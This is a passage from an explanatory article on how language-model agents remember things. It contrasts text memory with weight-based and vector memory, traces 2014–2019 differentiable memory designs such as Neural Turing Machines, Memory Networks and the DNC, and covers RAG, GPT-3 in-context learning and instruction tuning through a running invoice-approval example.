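# Why language-model agents keep their memory in natural-language text

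## How a language-model agent can remember anything

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to choose its next action. Software gives the model a task and a description of the situation, the model responds in text, and the software carries out the response, for example by sending an email or running a search. The software then gives the model the result and prompts it again. Companies use such agents to write code, answer customers and handle office work. Much of this work takes days or weeks, so an agent needs access to information it received days earlier.

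Most agents remember things by keeping notes, summaries and records outside the model in ordinary language. The agent's software later puts the useful ones back into the model's input. This is called text memory. In the 2010s, researchers worked on a different approach, differentiable memory, in which a network learned during training to write and read a store of vectors (lists of numbers) that only the network could use.

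### Nothing carries over from one call to the next

Suppose an office agent pays suppliers, and on Monday a manager writes to it, "Invoices over 5,000 euros need Dana's approval." On Thursday a bill for 6,200 euros comes in, and the agent's software makes a new call to the model (one request that gets one reply). The model has no access to the rule unless the software includes Monday's message in that request.

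A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model turns input into output. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. The weights are normally frozen, meaning they do not change while the model is in use, so Monday's conversation leaves no trace in them. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which presents a framework for describing agents, calls language models "stateless", the standard term for keeping nothing between calls. An agent that seems to remember has memory modules around the model.

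Commercial interfaces work the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says the interface is stateless by default and tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. Developers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves. The office's software could therefore send a history in which the agent agreed on Monday to a limit of 8,000 euros, and the model would have no record of its own to check this against.

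Some services now store the conversation history for the developer. OpenAI offers stored conversations that developers can resume across sessions and devices, and Anthropic added a similar feature in beta on 2 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic's threads expire five minutes after the last request. These features save the developer from resending everything, but the model itself still retains nothing between requests. OpenAI still describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and when a developer chains responses together, it bills all the earlier input again.

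According to *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from traditional ones, statelessness lets the same model handle very different queries, because it isn't tied to any particular context. But commitments and preferences disappear unless somebody supplies them again. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that reads the same introductory file every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday.

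Only a limited amount of text can be put back. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones, and its context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens, which is enough for a great many office rules. But Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, so sending everything every time is a poor solution even when it fits.

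As a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) reads, it computes key and value vectors for each token and stores them in the KV cache, which saves it from recomputing them when it produces the next tokens. The cache can be kept between requests, but it gives the model no information that the text would not. OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes by default on its newer models, and charges a tenth of the normal input price or less when a request reuses it. A new request can reuse the cache only if it begins with exactly the same content as the old one, so someone must still store the text and send it again.

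### Text, weights and vectors

If the rule about Dana is to survive until Thursday, it has to sit somewhere. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, sort the possibilities by where the information resides and what form it takes. They distinguish:

- token-level memory, which consists of separate units outside the model that people or software can inspect and change one at a time;
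- parametric memory, which stores information by changing weights, either the model's own or those of an added module;
- latent memory, which stores information as the model's internal vectors, such as a KV cache.

Hu and colleagues report that token-level memory is the most common form and has the largest literature. The category is slightly wider than text memory because it also includes pieces of images and sound. Its boundaries are not entirely clear, since they place external stores of KV vectors outside agent memory in one chapter, then list several systems of that kind under latent memory in the next. The division still works well enough for the invoice rule.

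Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NextMem*, write out how each form enters the model's computation. Slightly simplified, their formulas are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{text:}\quad & \mathrm{LLM}(\theta;\; p \,\|\, s \,\|\, c)\\
\text{weights:}\quad & \mathrm{LLM}(\theta+\Delta\theta;\; p \,\|\, s)\\
\text{vectors:}\quad & \mathrm{LLM}(\theta;\; p \,\|\, s,\; C)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p$ for the instructions, $s$ for the current situation (Thursday's bill) and $\|$ for joining texts end to end. The remembered information is $c$ if it is text, $\Delta\theta$ if it is a change to the weights, and $C$ if it is vectors fed into the model alongside the text.

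When the rule is stored as text, it is a 46-character line in a memory store, the place where an agent's records are kept, such as a file, a database or a table. On Thursday the software finds the line and places it next to the bill, and the model must recognize that 6,200 is more than 5,000 and write to Dana. This relies on in-context learning, a pretrained model's ability to do a task from instructions or examples in its input without any change to its weights. Researchers came to appreciate this ability in 2020 and 2021. If the limit rises, the manager opens the file and changes a number. She can see what the store contains, but seeing a rule there doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. Legibility is how far a person can tell from a memory store both what it contains and what it will make the agent do.

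Storing the rule in weights takes more preparation. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Somebody collects sample invoices with the right decision for each and trains the model until it gets them right. The training can change the model's own weights or an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed (LoRA is the usual kind). Other methods are quicker for single facts. MEND, which Hu and colleagues cover, uses small extra networks to modify the training step so that edits are fast. DyPRAG, which Zhang and colleagues use as a comparison, turns a paragraph directly into a LoRA adapter.

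After that, Thursday's request needs to include only the bill, and the rule takes up no room in the context window. But the manager can no longer open the rule and read it. To find out whether the model has learned "over 5,000" or "5,000 and over", the manager would have to test it on invoices of both kinds. Hu and colleagues add that updating a model's own weights is costly and tends to damage what it knew before. An adapter is easier to undo, since removing it restores the original model.

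For the vector version, the simplest method is to save the KV cache that the model computed while it read the sentence. It is surprisingly large. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads in each, and every head produces a key and a value of 128 numbers per token:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536$$

*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives this count per token. At two bytes per number, it comes to 131,072 bytes, the figure in *KV-LTM* (2026). If the sentence is about a dozen tokens long, its cache takes about 1.6 megabytes, roughly 34,000 times as much as its 46 characters. The size depends on the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its keys and values, and 516 kilobytes for the largest Llama 3.1. The same dozen tokens would therefore need about 0.8 megabytes in DeepSeek-V3 and 6.2 megabytes in Llama 3.1.

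In return, the model does not have to process the sentence again. A trained encoder can also greatly reduce storage. The one that Zhang and colleagues built turns a passage into just 15 vectors. Either way, the manager who opens the file sees numbers instead of text. The vectors are also specific to a particular model. For example, a cache from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, has the wrong shape for Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80.

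This unreadability seems to protect privacy less than Hu and colleagues suggest, at least for vectors like NextMem's, because Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder specifically to rebuild the original text from them.

### Writing, revising and retrieving

A place to keep the rule is only part of a memory. Something must also decide that Monday's sentence is worth keeping, deal with it when it goes out of date, and bring it up at the right moment. Hu and colleagues describe this as three operations on a memory state $M_t$, meaning everything the memory holds at step $t$:

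$$M^{\text{form}}_{t+1} = F(M_t, \phi_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = E(M^{\text{form}}_{t+1}), \qquad m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q)$$

$F$ (formation) writes. It takes the material of the current step, $\phi_t$, which may include tool results, plans and feedback, and picks out what could be useful later. $E$ (evolution) revises: it merges duplicates, settles conflicts and throws things away. $R$ (retrieval) looks at the current observation $o_t$ and the task $Q$ and returns the relevant part of the memory, $m_t$. The agent then chooses its action from all of these:

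$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's way of deciding, in practice mostly a call to the language model.

In the office, $F$ has to pick the rule about Dana out of a conversation that may also have covered parking and holidays. Suppose the manager raises the limit to 8,000 euros a few weeks later. $F$ writes a second sentence, and $E$ should remove the older one or mark it as out of date. If $E$ does neither, the store holds two rules that look equally valid, and what happens to a bill for 6,200 euros depends on which one $R$ returns.

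Retrieval is difficult here because the bill probably contains neither the word "approval" nor Dana's name. Du notes that an agent's immediate input is often a poor search query, and that some systems therefore have the model write a better one first.

An agent does not have to run all three operations at every step. A very simple one appends each observation to a log and reads the log once, at the start of a task. More elaborate agents differ mainly in what controls the cycle. Du describes fixed rules (summarise every so many turns, delete after so many days), policies trained by reinforcement learning, and control by the model itself through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model that the surrounding software carries out, returning the result as text. With any of these methods, errors can compound, because what the agent writes affects its later decisions, which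 in turn affect what it writes. Du warns that one bad record can do harm for many steps.

The notation also applies to memory that isn't text. With parametric memory, writing and revising are both done by further training, and there is no separate retrieval step because the altered weights are used in every computation. With text, each operation leaves words that a person could read: the new note, the changed note, and the notes included in Thursday's request.

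### A vector database of notes is still text memory

Many agents keep their notes in a vector database, but they mostly remember in text and use the vectors to find relevant notes. Each vector, called an embedding, represents a piece of text, and OpenAI explains that a small distance between two embeddings suggests that the texts are closely related. When the bill arrives, the software computes an embedding for it (or for a query about it), finds the nearest stored embeddings, and puts the text of the matching notes into the model's input.

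The software developer Simon Willison did much the same to list related articles at the bottom of each page of his website. He computed an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each of the site's 472 articles and stored them in its database. The embeddings only help select the links, and a visitor who follows one reads the article's text.

If the office loses the embeddings in its database, it can restore search by running the notes through an embedding model again. If it loses only the notes, the software can still detect that something from Monday resembles the new bill, but it has no sentence to give the language model.

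NextMem also searches by vectors, but it counts as latent memory because it feeds the vectors it finds, rather than words, directly into the model. A model turns any text into vectors when it computes, so the classification depends on what the agent keeps between calls and hands to the model.

Vector search makes text memory harder to judge from outside. A note affects a model call only if the search retrieves it, and a person reading the notes cannot tell which ones it will retrieve.

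Most agents would store the rule about Dana as a sentence, although text is not obviously the best choice. Text takes up part of the context window on every call, the search for it can fail, and the model has to process the same words each time unless they are cached. Storing the rule in the model's weights avoids all three problems, and storing it as vectors can at least reduce the space and the repeated processing.

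## 2014–2019: memory as vectors a network was trained to read and write

In the early 2010s, the usual network for reading a sequence was the LSTM, which takes in one item at a time and stores what it retains in an internal state of fixed size. The number of weights grows with the square of that state's size, as Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) note in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, so a large state takes a lot of computation. In October 2014, groups at Google DeepMind and Facebook each proposed moving the memory outside the network, where it could grow without adding weights.

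### The Neural Turing Machine

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) introduced the DeepMind design, in which a network called the controller reads from and writes to a matrix of numbers. In the paper's experiments, the matrix had 128 rows of 20 numbers each. At every step, the controller receives the next input and what it last read from the matrix, then produces an output and instructions for reading and writing.

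To read, the controller produces a key $k$, a vector as long as a row, and a positive number $\beta$ that sets how sharply to focus. The key is compared with each row $M(i)$ by cosine similarity $K$, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A softmax then turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result of the read is the weighted sum of all the rows:

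$$w(i)=\frac{\exp(\beta K[k,M(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta K[k,M(j)])}, \qquad r=\sum_i w(i)\,M(i)$$

This is content addressing, in which the controller finds a row by its contents and an approximate match is enough. Suppose three rows have similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, $\beta$ is 5, and the first numbers in the rows are 4, −2 and 1. The read is then calculated as follows.

| Row | Similarity | $\exp(5K)$ | Weight | First number | Weight × number |
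|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90.02 | 0.954 | 4 | 3.815 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.017 | −2 | −0.035 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.72 | 0.029 | 1 | 0.029 |

The controller gets 3.81, which is close to the 4 in row 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the weights would be 0.51, 0.23 and 0.26, and the result would be 1.85, which is not close to any of the three.

A write first erases and then adds:

$$M_t(i)=M_{t-1}(i)\,[1-w(i)\,e]+w(i)\,a$$

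The erase vector $e$ holds numbers between 0 and 1, and $a$ holds the new content. Suppose the controller writes a 7 to replace the 4 in row 1, using the same weights and an erase value just under 1. Row 1 ends up at about 6.86. The other two rows also change slightly, from −2 to −1.84 and from 1 to 1.17.

An ordinary computer would change only one row of memory. Graves and colleagues deliberately spread each read and write across the rows using weights. If the controller picked only the best-matching row, a slightly different key would usually pick the same row, and training would have no signal for improving the key. With weights, a small change in the key makes a small change in the output, so gradient descent can trace the final error back through each read and write and adjust the controller.

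The controller can also move its focus one row up or down from the previous step's row, which lets it go through a list in order. Graves and colleagues found this essential for some kinds of generalisation.

"Neural Turing Machines" tested the design on five small tasks. In one, the network saw a series of random eight-bit vectors and had to reproduce it. After training on series of up to 20 vectors, it could copy series of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes, while a plain LSTM got rapidly worse beyond 20. On a series of 120, it repeated one vector, which shifted all the later ones by one place. In another task, the network saw a list of items, then one item from the list, and had to produce the next. The Neural Turing Machine learned this almost perfectly in about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM still made errors after a million.

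The matrix served as short-term memory, which Graves and colleagues compared to human working memory. They reset the matrix at the start of every sequence, so only the trained weights carried over.

### Memory Networks and what their slots held

At Facebook, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, stored something quite different. Their basic model puts each incoming sentence into the next free slot in its original form. Vectors come in when the model looks for a sentence that fits the question $x$. It scores every stored sentence $y$ by

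$$s(x,y)=\Phi_x(x)^\top U^\top U\,\Phi_y(y)$$

where $\Phi_x$ and $\Phi_y$ turn a sentence into a list of the words it contains, and $U$ is a learned matrix that converts the list into an embedding. The model takes the best match, adds it to the question, and searches again. Asked "Where is the milk now?", it first finds "Joe left the milk" and then "Joe travelled to the office". A second learned score picks the answer, "office", from the words the model knows.

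Weston and colleagues explain in a footnote why they stored raw text. Storing the embeddings would save time after training, but during training the embedding weights keep changing and "the stored vectors would go stale". So one of the first trained memories kept readable sentences and used vectors to find them, much as agents with vector databases do now.

Training could not trace errors back through the model's choice of a single best sentence, so someone had to label which sentences supported each answer. With those labels, the model answered 99.9 percent of the hardest questions about a simulated world of people carrying objects between rooms, compared with 29 percent for an LSTM. The same method worked on a store of 14 million short statements, but comparing a question with all of them was slow. Grouping similar words and searching only the matching groups made it about 80 times faster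 with little loss of accuracy.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for the labels by making the choice soft. Their model turns each sentence into two vectors, $m_i$ for matching and $c_i$ for reading out. With the question as a vector $u$, one round of reading, which they call a hop, is

$$p_i=\mathrm{softmax}(u^\top m_i), \qquad o=\sum_i p_i\,c_i, \qquad u_{\text{next}}=u+o$$

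The model usually makes three hops before it answers. Errors now pass back through every hop, so the model can be trained on questions and answers alone.

They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short computer-generated stories. With 10,000 training examples of each kind, their best version got 4.2 percent of answers wrong. The earlier model, which had the labels, got 3.2 percent wrong, and an LSTM got 36.4 percent wrong. In one version of the model, going from one hop to three cut the error from 24.5 to 7.9 percent.

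The slots now contained vectors, but each vector came from a known sentence, so a person could still see which sentences the model was reading. In one story, the question was "Where is the milk?" The first two hops gave weights of 0.88 and 1.00 to "John took the milk there", and the third gave all its weight to "John moved to the hallway". The model correctly answered "hallway". It did not select what to store, and in these experiments its memory held the last 50 sentences.

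### The Differentiable Neural Computer

DeepMind's next design did decide what to write, and it managed its space better than the Neural Turing Machine. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, published in *Nature* in October 2016, introduced it as the Differentiable Neural Computer, or DNC. It has two main additions. One is a record of which rows are in use, so that the network can free a row and fill it again. The other is a table $L$ of the order in which rows were filled, where $L(i,j)$ is close to 1 if the network wrote to row $i$ right after row $j$. If $w$ holds the weights of the last read, the next read can follow the order in either direction:

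$$f=L\,w \quad\text{(what came next)}, \qquad b=L^\top w \quad\text{(what came before)}$$

The controller blends these with content addressing. It can therefore recall a list in order even when the items are scattered around the matrix.

The DNC learned to answer questions about stories, find shortest paths, and work out missing relationships in family trees. It also learned to solve a puzzle with moving blocks, but by reinforcement learning, where the network gets a reward for success instead of a correct answer to imitate. The DNC answered 96 percent of the story questions correctly, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind just learned to read the London Underground map*. In the same article, Graves conceded that the questions look trivial to a person.

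More impressively, the network could plan a route on a map it had never seen, such as part of the London Underground. According to Scientific American, it trained on randomly generated maps, then wrote the connections between the Underground stations into its memory and used them to find the route. The weights held a general method for using maps while the memory matrix held the particular map, which is similar to the division in today's agents.

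### Large memories were expensive to train

Each read and write involves every row, so the work per step grows in proportion to the size of the memory. Training makes this worse because tracing an error back to an earlier step requires the matrix as it was at that step, and a simple implementation keeps a full copy for every step.

Rae and colleagues found that training a Neural Turing Machine on a sequence of 100 steps took about 30 mebibytes of computer memory with 64 rows and over 29 gibibytes with 64,000. With a million rows, one forward and backward pass took 12 seconds. The DNC needed even more memory because its table of links has an entry for every pair of rows. Rae and colleagues couldn't get past 2,048 rows with a simple implementation on a machine with 32 gibibytes, though the DNC's designers had proposed a more efficient way to handle the links. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had also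 doubted that smooth lookups would scale to larger memories.

Rae and colleagues' design, Sparse Access Memory, avoids most of this memory use and computing time. It reads only the rows closest to the key, typically four or eight, and finds them with a search index. It also writes to only a few rows, and it records each change so that it can undo them one by one during the backward pass. With 64,000 rows, the 100-step run needed 7.8 mebibytes, and a pass with a million rows took 7 milliseconds. The sparse version learned about as well as the full one, and better on some tasks. *Adaptive Memory Networks* (2018) aimed to speed up answers by sorting a story's contents into banks and searching only the relevant ones.

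By 2016 researchers had a workable way to reduce the computing resources that large memories needed, so those demands alone probably don't explain why the approach wasn't used outside research.

### Two runs of the same training could end very differently

Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that their model sometimes failed badly on a task depending only on its random starting weights, so they trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. Graves and colleagues had to cap the size of the training adjustments. Hsin rebuilt the DNC as a graduate student at Stanford and also described how hard it was to optimise, in *Implementation and Optimization of Differentiable Neural Computers*.

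Rae and colleagues report the clearest figures. They trained several designs on all 20 bAbI tasks together, 15 times each, and chose the best run by its performance on a separate validation set.

| Design | Error in best run | Average error over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no external memory | 28.0% | 28.7% ± 0.5 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 17.5% | 26.6% ± 3.7 |
| DNC | 5.2% | 12.8% ± 4.7 |
| DNC with sparse access | 2.9% | 6.4% ± 2.5 |

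On average, the Neural Turing Machine barely improved on a network with no external memory. The DNC's average error was more than twice that of its best run. The gap was widest on path-finding questions, where the best DNC got 4.3 percent wrong and the average was 44.9 percent. Sparse access also helped, but its average error was still more than double that of its best run. A researcher can train 15 networks and publish the best one, but a company would have to repeat that search for each new kind of work that needed a memory.

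### Each memory came with one trained skill

It would have had to do so often, because the networks could use their memory only for the kind of task they had been trained on. Graves and colleagues trained a new Neural Turing Machine for each of their five tasks and sized it to suit the task. With the simpler of their two kinds of controller, copying took 100 hidden units and one set of read and write heads, while sorting took 512 units and eight sets. Even within a task, a network trained to repeat a series up to ten times could continue past ten, but it failed to keep track of the number of repeats and to stop at the right point.

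The bAbI results are a partial exception, since one network learned to answer 20 kinds of question. But it trained on 10,000 examples of each, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. In the office from the earlier example, a DNC would have needed thousands of practice invoices before it could use the sentence about Dana. The pretrained language models of 2020 and 2021 could follow such a sentence the first time it appeared in their input.

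Researchers at the time noticed how simple the problems were. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) calls the Neural Turing Machine's demonstrations "noticeably elementary", and Rae and colleagues wrote that networks of this type had had "limited success in real world application". In their own test on real data, the network had to learn the labels of new handwritten characters, taken from 50 alphabets, from a few examples of each. It did much better than chance with 500 characters, although it had trained on far shorter sequences. Research on such designs continued, and *MEMO* (2020) reports solving long versions of two tasks that the other architectures it tested could not solve. These tasks were still fairly artificial. One involved linking pairs of items, and the other involved finding a path through a graph.

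### The contents made sense only to the network that wrote them

In IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Deep Mind Boosts Memory to Navigate London Underground*, Jay McClelland, a cognitive scientist who reviewed the DNC paper for *Nature*, compared the DNC's memory to the address books and Rolodexes people once used. The comparison fits what the memory does, but people can read an address book directly, unlike the vectors in the DNC's memory.

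The Neural Turing Machine learned its own code for what it stored. In the list task, each item consisted of three vectors, and after each item the controller wrote a single vector that stood for all three. When it saw an item again, it computed the same code, found the matching row and moved to the next one. Graves and colleagues worked this out from plots of where the network had read and written. They could do so because the memory was tiny and they knew exactly what had gone in, but someone who had only the matrix would not have known what its numbers stood for.

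A different network could not read the vectors either, because nothing in its training would have taught it the same code. Weston and colleagues' remark about stale vectors suggests that even the same network might be unable to use its old records after further training. These limits mattered little while researchers cleared the memory after every sequence, but they would be a problem for a business that wanted to keep its records when it replaced the model.

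### The network learned what was worth storing

The Neural Turing Machine learned to compress three vectors into one without being programmed to, because doing so reduced the error in its answers. For the sorting task, where each vector came with a priority, it appears to have learned to use the priority to decide which row to write to, so that it could then read the rows in order. Training improved writing, revising and retrieving together, guided only by how far the final answer was from the right one.

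Text memory has no such guidance by default. If an office agent fails to note the rule about Dana and later pays a bill it shouldn't have, its note-taking won't improve from the mistake unless somebody rewrites its instructions or sets up training for it. Later work on learned memory, such as Titans, went back to training a network to manage its own storage.

The error signal was not always enough to teach a network what to write, though, because it has to travel back from the mistake to the moment of writing. Rae and colleagues considered it an achievement to train over more than 4,000 steps without a break. MERLIN, a system described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), learned what to put in its memory by practising prediction, which needs no rewards or correct answers from outside.

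## 2020–2021: pretrained models that use text placed in their input

The memory networks of the 2010s learned language and how to use their memory at the same time, from training examples for a particular kind of task. By 2020, researchers usually started from a pretrained model, which had already been trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of general text. Such a model can use a stored sentence placed in its input without a separately trained mechanism for reading memory, because it processes the sentence like any other text.

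Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, tested this on BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. Without fine-tuning BERT, they gave it statements with a blank, such as "X was born in ___", first alone and then with a Wikipedia passage. They compared it with DrQA, an older system with a reading component trained on questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of blanks each system filled correctly on its first guess.

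| Statements | BERT alone | BERT with a passage found by search | BERT with a passage known to be relevant | DrQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth dates | 1.4 | 43.1 | 98.1 | 42.9 |
| Average over all kinds | 30.5 | 42.8 | 63.6 | 27.2 |

Birth dates give the fairest comparison of how well BERT and DrQA use passages, because BERT had hardly any of these dates stored in its weights. BERT answered from the passages found by DrQA's search engine about as well as DrQA's trained reader did. BERT's larger lead on average comes partly from facts already stored in its weights, since its average was higher than DrQA's even without a passage.

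BERT could also ignore an irrelevant passage, provided the input marked the boundary between the passage and the question. When Petroni and colleagues supplied a passage about a different subject, the average score fell by only half a point with the boundary marked, but by 12.4 points without it.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

An overlapping group, mostly at Facebook, built a more complete system the same month. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called it RAG. Its memory was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. It had two main parts:

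- The retriever finds passages. One BERT model, the document encoder, computes an embedding $d(z)$ for every passage $z$ in advance. A second, the query encoder, computes an embedding $q(x)$ for the question $x$. The search returns the passages whose embeddings have the largest product with it.
- The generator writes the answer $y$. This is BART, a pretrained model with about 400 million weights, and its input is simply the question joined to a passage.

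BART processes each of the top $k$ passages separately, and RAG adds up the results, giving more weight to passages that match the question better:

$$p(z\mid x)\propto \exp\!\big(d(z)^\top q(x)\big), \qquad p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top }k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

Suppose the question is "Who is the President of Peru?" and the search returns two passages, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If BART gives the answer "Martín Vizcarra" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.1 with the second, the answer's total probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If that answer is right, training adjusts the query encoder to increase the first passage's weight. The Neural Turing Machine also used a weighted sum so that training could adjust the weights, but it blended the contents of its memory rows, whereas RAG blends only the answer probabilities and leaves each passage as ordinary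 text.

RAG still needed training. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the query encoder and BART for each task. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they used 79,169 questions with answers. They left the document encoder and the stored embeddings fixed, because changing the encoder would have meant recomputing the embeddings repeatedly. Weston and colleagues had stored raw sentences in 2014 to avoid the same problem.

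The retriever had already been trained on questions with known supporting passages, and most of its skill seems to have come from that training. When Lewis and colleagues froze it and fine-tuned only BART, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.0 to 41.2 percent. When they replaced the retriever with an ordinary word-matching search, accuracy was 31.8 percent. During joint training on some other tasks, such as writing stories, the retriever began to return the same passages regardless of the input, and BART learned to ignore them.

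On the Natural Questions test set, the best version of RAG, with about 626 million weights, answered 44.5 percent of the questions correctly. T5, which had 11 billion weights but received no passages, answered 34.5 percent correctly.

Lewis and colleagues contrast their collection of passages with memory networks. They write that their memory is raw text, which makes it "human-readable", so people can inspect what the model used, and "human-writable", so people can update it by editing the passages. This contrast fits the later memory networks better than the first one, which also stored sentences in their original form. The newer element was a reader that had learned English before it was trained on the task's questions.

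### Swapping one Wikipedia for another

Lewis and colleagues tested whether they could update RAG by changing only its text. They built a second index, a searchable collection of passages with their embeddings, from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They then listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between the dates of the two indexes, and asked "Who is …?" about each one. The system's weights stayed the same throughout.

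| | Correct for the 2016 leaders | Correct for the 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| With the 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the index therefore changed most of the answers without further training. The 12 percent may come partly from newer articles that still mention former leaders.

The questions were simple, though, and all of one kind. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) gave a different retrieval system a copy of Wikipedia from February 2021 and tested it on a wider range of questions. It was about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since its training data was collected than on questions whose answers had not. The two results are compatible, because Lewis and colleagues had no unchanged questions in their test. New text helps a great deal, but it may not bring the system up to its usual accuracy.

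One likely reason is that the model still has the old answer in its weights. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model answered correctly and changed the answer in the passage. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and one fine-tuned on news stories up to 75 percent. Larger models gave the original answer more often. Adding altered passages to the training data almost eliminated this behavior, and *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports little of it in systems whose search usually finds the answer.

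This matters to anyone who reads a memory store to predict what an agent will do. The office's rule about Dana is fairly safe, because the training text is unlikely to name a different person for that job. A note that corrects a well-known fact is at more risk, since the old version may appear many times in the training text. Longpre and colleagues found the problem was worst on questions that resembled the training data.

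### In-context learning in GPT-3

RAG's generator could take a passage as input, but it needed training on thousands of examples to learn how to use the passage. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that a large enough model could often perform a task from instructions or examples in its input. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and had been trained only to predict the next token. They tested it in three settings, all with frozen weights. In the zero-shot setting, the input contains an instruction and no examples. One-shot adds one worked example, and few-shot adds as many as fit, usually 10 to 100 in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens.

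Two of their tasks show how much the examples could matter. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage in its input and is scored on how much its answers overlap with the correct ones. In the other task, it has to recover a word with random symbols inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (score out of 100) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
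| Removing the symbols (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

The CoQA passage contained the facts, and GPT-3 needed little help to use them. The best fine-tuned system scored 90.7 on CoQA. The symbol puzzle was unlike most of GPT-3's training text, and its score there depended mostly on the examples. So a stored fact may work well by itself, while a note about an unusual procedure may need an example or two.

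Brown and colleagues also made up words and defined each one once. After reading that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." The meaning could not have been in the model's weights, so GPT-3 had to take it from the input, much as an agent must when it uses a note. The test was informal and produced only five sentences, one of them awkward. Given the verb "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other".

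Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its input or recognised ones from its training, and thought the answer probably varied by task. Either would be enough for practical work such as processing invoices. Model size mattered more, because smaller models gained less from the same examples. This may be why few people had thought of using the input to hold a memory.

Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, later removed the training that retrieval still required. They used a standard word-matching search to choose a passage, then put it in front of the input of an unmodified model. This improved the model's prediction of text about as much as making the model two to three times larger. They argue that earlier designs had not spread widely because they required changes to the model and retraining. Their method also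 works when a developer can reach the model only through an API (an interface for sending requests to a company's servers), as with GPT-3.

### Instruction tuning made notes more dependable

A sentence like "Invoices over 5,000 euros need Dana's approval" comes with no worked examples, so it resembles the zero-shot setting, where GPT-3 was often at its weakest. Instruction tuning improved zero-shot performance by fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, which made it better at following instructions for other tasks too. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights tuned on more than 60 datasets. Without examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

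*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, many of them from its customers, and to rank the models' responses. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written responses, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used the predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

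The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 also had examples in its input. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably. On tasks that should draw only on the input, such as summarising, its responses contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Both improvements help an agent that works from notes, but the 21 percent rate is still high for work such as keeping a company's accounts.

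The evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when given written feedback. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time and the smallest 1.0 percent. The largest InstructGPT scored 35.6 percent, slightly worse than the largest untuned model.

Models were also sensitive to wording. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that accuracy drops considerably when an instruction is phrased in a way the model did not see during tuning. A manager might reword a rule as "Dana signs off anything above 5k" without changing its meaning. She could understand both versions and still not know which one the model would follow more reliably.

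### The models had no training in what to write down

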